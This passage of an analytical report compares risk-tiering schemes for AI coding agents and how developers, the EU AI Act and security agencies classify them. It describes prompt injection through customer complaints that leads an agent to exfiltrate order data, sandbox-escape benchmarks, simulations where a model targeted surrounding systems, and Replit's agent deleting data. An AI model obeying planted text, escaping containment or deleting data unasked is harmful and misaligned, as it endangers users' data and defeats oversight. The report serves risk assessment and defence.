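Taking the highest score is a safe way to screen agents quickly, as long as each dimension can cause serious harm alone. Multiplying the scores is better for showing whether a restriction helped. Scoring risk by risk is the most useful of the three for someone who has to configure an agent, because each risk comes with its controls and the shop can see what to do next. It is also the most work, since Set-up C needs 72 scores under GovTech's scheme and four under CBRA.

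All three leave out how capable the model is, which matters for coding agents. If the shop replaced GPT-5.6 Terra with GPT-6.1 Terra in set-up C, the TrustX and CBRA scores would stay the same. GovTech's register includes the risk that a model isn't capable or reliable enough, which a better model would make less likely. It also includes unauthorised privilege escalation, which could become more likely with a model that is better at breaking into systems, but the assessor would have to make that connection herself.

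### Risk from combined capabilities

Some dangers exist only when an agent has several capabilities together. In June 2025 the programmer Simon Willison called one such combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. If an agent has all three, an attacker can plant an instruction in the untrusted content that makes the agent read the private data and send it to the attacker. Removing any one of the three capabilities prevents this kind of theft.

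Set-up C has all three if the agent reads customer complaints, since it can also read the orders and reach outside systems. In set-up B, the agent reads the shop's private code and may come across hostile text in a downloaded project, but a sandbox that blocks network access prevents it from sending data out.

None of the three schemes has a rule for this. TrustX would put most such agents in Tier 3, because an external path for data scores 3 on its own. But it has no dimension for untrusted content, so the tier would stay the same if the shop blocked the attack by stopping the agent from reading complaints. CBRA has no factor for untrusted content either. It focuses on consequences and mostly doesn't cover how an attacker might get in.

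Khoo and colleagues acknowledge the problem and count risks from interacting capabilities among the residual risks, which the team considers only after choosing its controls. By then, the team may have left out controls it needed. Suppose an assessor rates the impact of hostile text as low because, taken alone, it only spoils a summary, and rates the likelihood of data exposure as low because only staff use the agent. Both risks fall below the threshold and get no controls, although together they allow the theft of the whole order database. A careful assessor would consider the whole system when scoring each risk, as Khoo and colleagues do for hostile websites, but the method doesn't require it.

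A company can easily fix this by adding three yes-or-no entries to the profile and rating any agent with three yeses as high risk, whatever its other scores. This rule would catch only data theft. A hostile complaint can make an agent delete orders even if the agent can't send data out, and Replit's agent deleted data without any attacker. An agent that can take destructive actions without human approval therefore needs a separate rule.

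### AIRQ: a vendor's scores for products

The security company Adversa AI does include the trifecta in its scoring. Its *AIRQ Introduction* describes a method that gives each product three scores: attack surface *A* (how easily someone can compromise it), blast radius *B*, and defence controls *D*. An agent with the whole trifecta gets at least 4.8 out of 10 for attack surface, even if its other answers would give a lower score. This minimum may not separate agents very well, because nearly all of the 100 agents in Adversa's June 2026 report have the whole trifecta, according to *98% of agents carry the lethal trifecta*, a blog post on the report.

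The headline score combines the three numbers:

AIRQ = *B* × (*A* × *D* / 7 + 5) / (*A* + 5)

When *D* is 7, which Adversa considers adequate defence, the fraction equals 1 and the score is *B*. A larger attack surface lowers the score when *D* is below 7 and raises it when *D* is above 7. A higher score is better, so with the same attack surface and defences, an agent that can do more damage gets a better score. Adversa intends this, because the score represents how much capability an organisation can reasonably adopt.

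The recommended interpretation labels a score of 6 or more "minimal risk" and a score below 3 "critical risk". An agent with the maximum blast radius and adequate defences scores 10 and counts as minimal risk. A harmless tool with a blast radius of 1 can't score above about 1.8 even with perfect defences, so it always counts as critical. The headline score is therefore unsuitable as a risk tier, and the separate scores for attack surface, blast radius and defence are more informative.

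AIRQ also applies to a product's documented default settings. The shop's three set-ups use the same product, so they would share one score.

#### Are the correlations built in?

According to the same blog post, the report's main finding is that tool execution alone explains 76% of the variation in blast radius. Much of this probably follows from the scoring. The tool execution factor, which is part of the attack surface, covers running code, the reach of file access and exposed credentials. Blast radius also includes factors for code execution, file access and credentials, which together make up half of its weight. An agent with full access to the machine therefore scores higher on both measures than an agent without a shell.

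Adversa argues that this avoids double counting, because one score reflects how easily an attacker reaches the shell and the other reflects how much damage the shell allows. The distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't make the scores independent. The same automated AI pipeline also produces both from the same evidence, although people review what it flags. A real test would compare the tool execution score with damage measured separately in incidents or experiments.

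The results for coding agents should also be interpreted carefully. In Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar*, Eugene Neelou, who leads the project, says that coding agents and computer agents have the largest attack surfaces and blast radiuses and the weakest defences. SecurityWeek attributes the poor defences to reliance on code review, which checks the output and not the agent's actions.

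The scoring rules also contribute, because they don't count optional sandboxes and give a product at most 1 out of 3 for action controls if it has an "always allow" button whose approvals never expire. The saved rules of Claude Code users suggest that such a button does weaken approval, but the cap applies even to products where a company's central deny rules would override the button. Adversa AI also cautions that rankings of agent classes aren't robust, and Neelou's comparison is such a ranking.

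### Agreement between assessors

Every scheme depends on judgement, so two people may reach different tiers for the same agent. Liu and colleagues name subjective scoring as a main limitation of TrustX, and Adversa accepts that two raters may disagree about the same product. None of the publications describing the four schemes reports a test in which several people independently scored the same agents.

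The TrustX examples show how easily a busy manager could misapply a scoring rubric, since even the people who wrote this one did. Liu and colleagues define a transaction agent by its ability to execute financial or commercial actions, yet they score it 1 for action authority. Under their rubric, a 1 is only for agents that read or advise, and a 3 is for full authority to execute transactions. They also score the agent 2 for persistence, although they describe it as keeping a history across sessions, which is a 3 under the rubric. Correcting either score would move the agent from Tier 2 to Tier 3.

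Setting the tier by the highest score magnifies such errors. If an assessor has a 5% chance of wrongly giving a 3 on each of twelve dimensions, and the errors are independent, she will put 46% of agents that belong in a lower tier into Tier 3. Multiplying scores magnifies small disagreements between assessors. If one assessor gives each of CBRA's four factors a 2 and another gives each a 3, the products are 16 and 81.

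Specific profile entries reduce disagreement between assessors but don't eliminate it. One assessor might call the shop's rented cloud account an internal system and another a third-party one, which changes the TrustX score for system reach. The shop could have two people score the same profile separately and then discuss any differences. The person who wants to deploy the agent shouldn't be the only scorer, since she benefits from a low tier. GovTech's scheme addresses this by having a central team validate and audit what developers declare.

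### Reassessment when the agent changes

All three schemes call for reassessment. TrustX requires it when an agent's capabilities, tools or deployment change. The Cloud Security Alliance wants new scores when an organisation adopts a system, renews the contract or materially changes the system. Khoo and colleagues recommend reviewing the risk register regularly.

Coding agents can change without anyone making a formal decision. Anthropic changed Claude Code's default permission mode in August 2026, and a developer can save a broad allow rule in a few seconds. A review at contract renewal could catch either change months late. Events that should trigger a new assessment include adding a credential, MCP server or skill, changing the permission mode or model, and turning on memory.

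The method also has to register the change. Once an agent is in Tier 3 of TrustX, giving it more access can't raise its tier. If the shop let the agent in set-up C issue refunds, a reassessment would return the same tier and might reassure people who should be worried.

Khan, Joyce and Habiba (2025), in *AGENTSAFE*, criticise certifying a system once and then assuming it will keep behaving. In their proposal, an organisation lists every tool and resource the agent can reach, links each to a risk, and writes the permitted uses as rules that software can enforce. A program then checks the agent's actions against those rules as the agent works. With this design, the organisation learns that a profile is outdated when the program blocks something new. The design would work less well for a coding agent with a shell, because the rules would have to cover individual commands.

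### Whether tiers predict harm

Risk tiers are useful only if agents in the high tier cause more harm than agents in the low one when both have the same safeguards. None of the three schemes comes with evidence of this. Khoo and colleagues say theirs has not yet been empirically evaluated and list validating the risks and controls as future work. Liu and colleagues call their scores illustrative. The Cloud Security Alliance supports CBRA with examples and comparisons to other fields, such as the security of industrial control systems.

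Scoring the agents involved in past incidents would be an easy way to check a tiering scheme, but it would not be convincing, because a scheme that rates nearly everything as high risk will catch nearly every incident. TrustX would correctly put Replit's agent in Tier 3, but it also puts autocomplete with notes there. The check has to include agents that did no harm, which case reports rarely cover.

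A proper study of whether tiers predict incidents would assign tiers to many deployments and then follow them. If 1% of high-tier deployments and 0.25% of low-tier ones had a serious incident each year, a one-year study would need roughly 1,700 deployments in each tier to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Safeguards could also hide this difference, because high-tier agents receive more of them. If the safeguards work, those agents may have no more incidents than the others, and accurate tiers would appear not to predict incidents.

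A study of near misses could be smaller because they are more common than actual harm. An organisation could count the dangerous actions that its permission rules or reviewing model blocked and compare the counts across tiers. Experiments that switch a single capability on and off could also help. If they showed that memory without access to anything important added little harm, that combination should no longer be enough to put an agent in Tier 3.

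## How AI developers and governments classify the same systems

A TrustX, CBRA or GovTech assessment applies to one deployment. AI developers and governments also classify coding agents, but on a different basis. OpenAI and Anthropic set thresholds mostly for a model's competence, before any customer has connected it to anything. The EU's AI Act classifies a system mainly by what it is for, and has separate rules for general-purpose models. Cybersecurity agencies concentrate on access. The online shop could classify set-up C under all three approaches and get largely unrelated results.

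### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals with "severe harm", meaning death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The loss of a small shop's orders is far below that. For cybersecurity there are two levels:

- **High:** the model removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks. It might automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice.
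- **Critical:** with tools, the model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

A model rated High needs safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. Both levels describe what the model could do if someone gave it the means. Set-up A would therefore be running a Critical model if the shop chose GPT-6 Astra, even though the set-up has no shell.

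In February 2026 OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, the first model it launched at that level. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company had no definitive evidence that the model belonged at that level but couldn't rule it out. The model had passed the thresholds on three tests: security puzzles, attacks on web applications and multi-step attacks on simulated networks. OpenAI had kept the previous Codex model below High because it wasn't consistent enough. The web test is meant to measure consistency, and the score on it rose only from 87% to 90%, so a small gain may have helped move the model up a class. The improvement on the simulated networks was much larger.

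On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out a Critical rating for the cyber capabilities of its model Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on September 1. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the flaws in training.

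Tests on real software provide better evidence. Experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and asked it to break into it, without suggesting how. Astra ran in the Codex harness with web access and up to 64 sub-agents. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a version that lacked some of the usual protections, and it needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In a second test, it started from an ordinary user's account and took control of a well-defended operating system within 12 hours.

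Irregular, the outside testing company, also found a large improvement. OpenAI reports that Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. It is also unclear whether one browser and one operating system count as "many" critical systems. OpenAI had to judge mixed evidence, and its decision is defensible because rating such a model too low would be a worse mistake than rating it too high.

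The 2025 framework commits OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. In practice, OpenAI paused the work on Astra that didn't meet its new controls and held back some training, then restarted a large training run on August 28. Since the framework never defined which safeguards are adequate for a Critical model, an outsider can't easily tell whether the new controls are. OpenAI was already rewriting the framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), but it released Astra under the 2025 definitions.

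#### What the rating changed for users

At launch, the public version of Astra could review code for security flaws but refused to create exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. Approved defenders can get broader access through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for a demonstration exploit by default and 92% with Daybreak Blue. Even with Daybreak Blue, it completed only 3.5% of a set of more advanced attack requests.

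OpenAI has a second programme, Daybreak Red, with models trained specifically for security work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that one of them, GPT-5.6-Cyber, answered 95% of advanced requests. GPT-6 Cyber followed on November 5, according to the announcements listed on OpenAI's *Safety* page.

These limits depend on who the user is and what she asks for, and they do little to protect the shop's own database. Deleting duplicate orders is routine work, so a filter against hacking is not designed to block it, and the agent in set-up C could still delete the wrong orders.

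A separate safeguard is more relevant to the shop's problem. OpenAI monitors Astra's reasoning and actions when it uses tools, and can stop a session that seems to exceed the user's instructions, such as by making destructive changes nobody requested. In Codex, the user may be able to review the action and let the session resume, while a task run through the API simply stops. OpenAI warns that false alarms are possible, including on long tasks. A false alarm at two in the morning could leave set-up C's work half finished. The monitor also runs alongside the agent, so a deletion may be complete before the monitor reacts.

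### Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic's best-documented recent decision concerns a threshold in its safety policy for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met this threshold. In the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, the company said it believed the model had not met the threshold but called that assessment uncertain.

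Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the filing and the system card can both be true, because the filing is based on Anthropic's overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, while the system card covers one model. So the threshold partly classifies a company's research, which no customer could record in a capability profile.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's research thresholds also differ. OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement requires either a superhuman research agent or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A company whose research had doubled in speed could meet Anthropic's threshold but fall well short of OpenAI's speed requirement.

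The consequences also differ. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reports critic Nathan Calvin's objection that version 3 of Anthropic's policy drops unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when the company can't give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic has still since decided to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. In the same announcement, chief executive Dario Amodei recommended waiting 60 to 90 days.

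Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a misuse goal that the company completed in October, which was to develop an automated way to find prompts that get past its filters for chemical and biological weapons. The shop can learn little about its agent from that or from the research threshold. OpenAI's cyber levels are more relevant because breaking into software is a coding skill.

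### The EU AI Act

The AI Act has no class for coding agents. Under Article 6, a system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, certain regulated products that need an outside safety assessment. It is also generally high-risk if its intended purpose is listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as critical infrastructure, education, employment, credit and law enforcement. Set-up C maintains a shop's website, which is not a listed purpose, so it is not high-risk even though it works unattended with the key to the live database.

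Annex III includes systems for monitoring and evaluating workers' performance. If the shop had its agent rate the developers from their commit history, the agent would become high-risk, even though the job needs only read access to the repository. Listed systems that pose no significant risk are exempt unless they profile people, as this one would. The shop would probably also take on a provider's legal duties under Article 25, because it would have given the product a high-risk purpose that the vendor didn't intend.

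Under the EU AI Act, new tools or more autonomy can change an agent's risk class only by changing what the agent is for. Connecting an agent to a water company's controls so that it can act as a safety component would make it high-risk. An agent that writes code for a recruitment system doesn't become high-risk for that reason alone, though the recruitment system probably is. Autonomy matters more once a system is high-risk, because Article 14 requires human oversight in proportion to the system's autonomy.

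The high-risk duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to August 2, 2028 for regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

#### General-purpose models

The models inside coding agents come under separate rules, which apply to suppliers such as OpenAI and not to the shop. The strictest rules are for models with "systemic risk". The law presumes this risk when training a model took more than 10^25 calculations, and the European Commission can designate other models. Annex XIII requires the Commission to consider a model's autonomy and the tools it can use, among other things. Tools and autonomy can therefore affect how the model is classified even when they don't directly affect how the shop's agent is classified.

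Suppliers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The code treats access to tools and the degree of human oversight as possible sources of systemic risk. Suppliers who follow it test their models with tools and a harness like those the models will have in use, but they are still assessing expected uses in general, without knowing about the shop's database key.

In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which explains how the company's practices fit the code and a Californian law. The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation. The new document's cyber offence category covers models that make large, sophisticated attacks much easier to start or much more damaging. Like the High and Critical levels, this category concerns what a model makes possible.

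### Security agencies

On May 1, 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies, announced it the same day. It is the first guidance from these countries specifically on the security of AI agents. The document is 30 pages long, according to Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026).

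According to PAI Platform's *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption of Agentic AI* (2026), the agencies recommend never giving an agent broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems, and using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly until security practices, tests and standards mature. In the passage that TinyFish quotes, they prioritise resilience, reversibility and containment over efficiency.

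Set-up C goes against most of this advice. The agent has a production key and can read every customer's order, and nobody is awake to undo a mistake. The advice would be the same if the agent ran on a much weaker model.

The guidance isn't law, but Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) expects regulators to ask for more over time and recommends keeping defensible records of how an organisation reduced its risks. A dated capability profile would be a reasonable first record.

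The shop could adapt older guidance on inventories and reassessment. The catalogue of security controls from NIST, the US standards institute, includes an inventory of a system's components, a new risk assessment after significant changes, and "least privilege", the rule that each user or program gets only the access its task requires. In 2025 NIST proposed versions of these controls for AI, with separate ones for single agents and for several agents working together. In February 2026 it launched an initiative on standards for agents.

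Singapore's media and communications regulator published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It is separate from GovTech's scheme. Organisations that follow the framework limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data before deployment, and decide at which points a person must approve an action. Set-up C has no such points, so the shop would need to add them to follow the framework, even if it narrowed the agent's access.

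### Three changes to set-up C

Suppose set-up C runs on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rates High, and the shop considers three changes separately. The last column is an interpretation of the joint guidance, which is advice and has no formal classes.

| | OpenAI's cyber level | EU AI Act | Joint agency guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up C as it is | High | Not high-risk | Too much access |
| GPT-6 Astra replaces GPT-5.6 Sol | **Critical** | Not high-risk | Too much access |
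| The agent loses the production key and all customer data | High | Not high-risk | **Much closer to the advice** |
| The agent also rates the developers | High | **High-risk** | Too much access |

Each change affects only one of the three answers, so a shop that followed just one of these routes would miss two changes that others consider important.

The case for classifying the model is that a developer can't see everything its customers will connect the model to, and some customers will choose dangerous settings on purpose. The group that used Claude Code for espionage, for example, would not have filled in an honest profile. A model can also do damage before it has any customers, as in the July 2026 intrusions. But a model's level is the same for every customer, so it doesn't help the shop choose between set-ups B and C.

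Classification by use covers harms other than hacking and deleted files. A developer whom an agent rates unfairly could lose her job, even if the agent has read-only access and runs on a mediocre model. Uses also change less often than models or permission settings, which suits a law that takes years to amend. But classification by use can miss an accident like Replit's if it happens in a use that legislators didn't think to list.

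Access is the part the shop controls and can change today, and it matters most for that kind of accident. However, a more competent model can get past more of the barriers that limit its access. OpenAI's Sandbox Bench has 22 challenges in which a model tries to break software similar to the software in OpenAI's own systems, including programs that filter outgoing network traffic. Astra succeeded on ten and GPT-5.6 Sol on one. The models had the source code, and OpenAI doesn't rely on any single layer of protection, so the result doesn't predict how often an agent would escape from a shop's sandbox.

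Astra also seems less likely to try. In simulations based on the Hugging Face incident, with the usual safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol targeted the surrounding systems in 56% of tests and Astra in none. The shop would face much the same trade-off as in the switch to GPT-6.1 Terra. These tests can't show which model is safer in a given sandbox.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a review, at each stage from training to release, of whether protections are sufficient for the model's "capabilities and access". The shop could do something similar on a small scale by retesting its sandbox and credential limits whenever it changes the model, even if every access entry in the profile stays the same.
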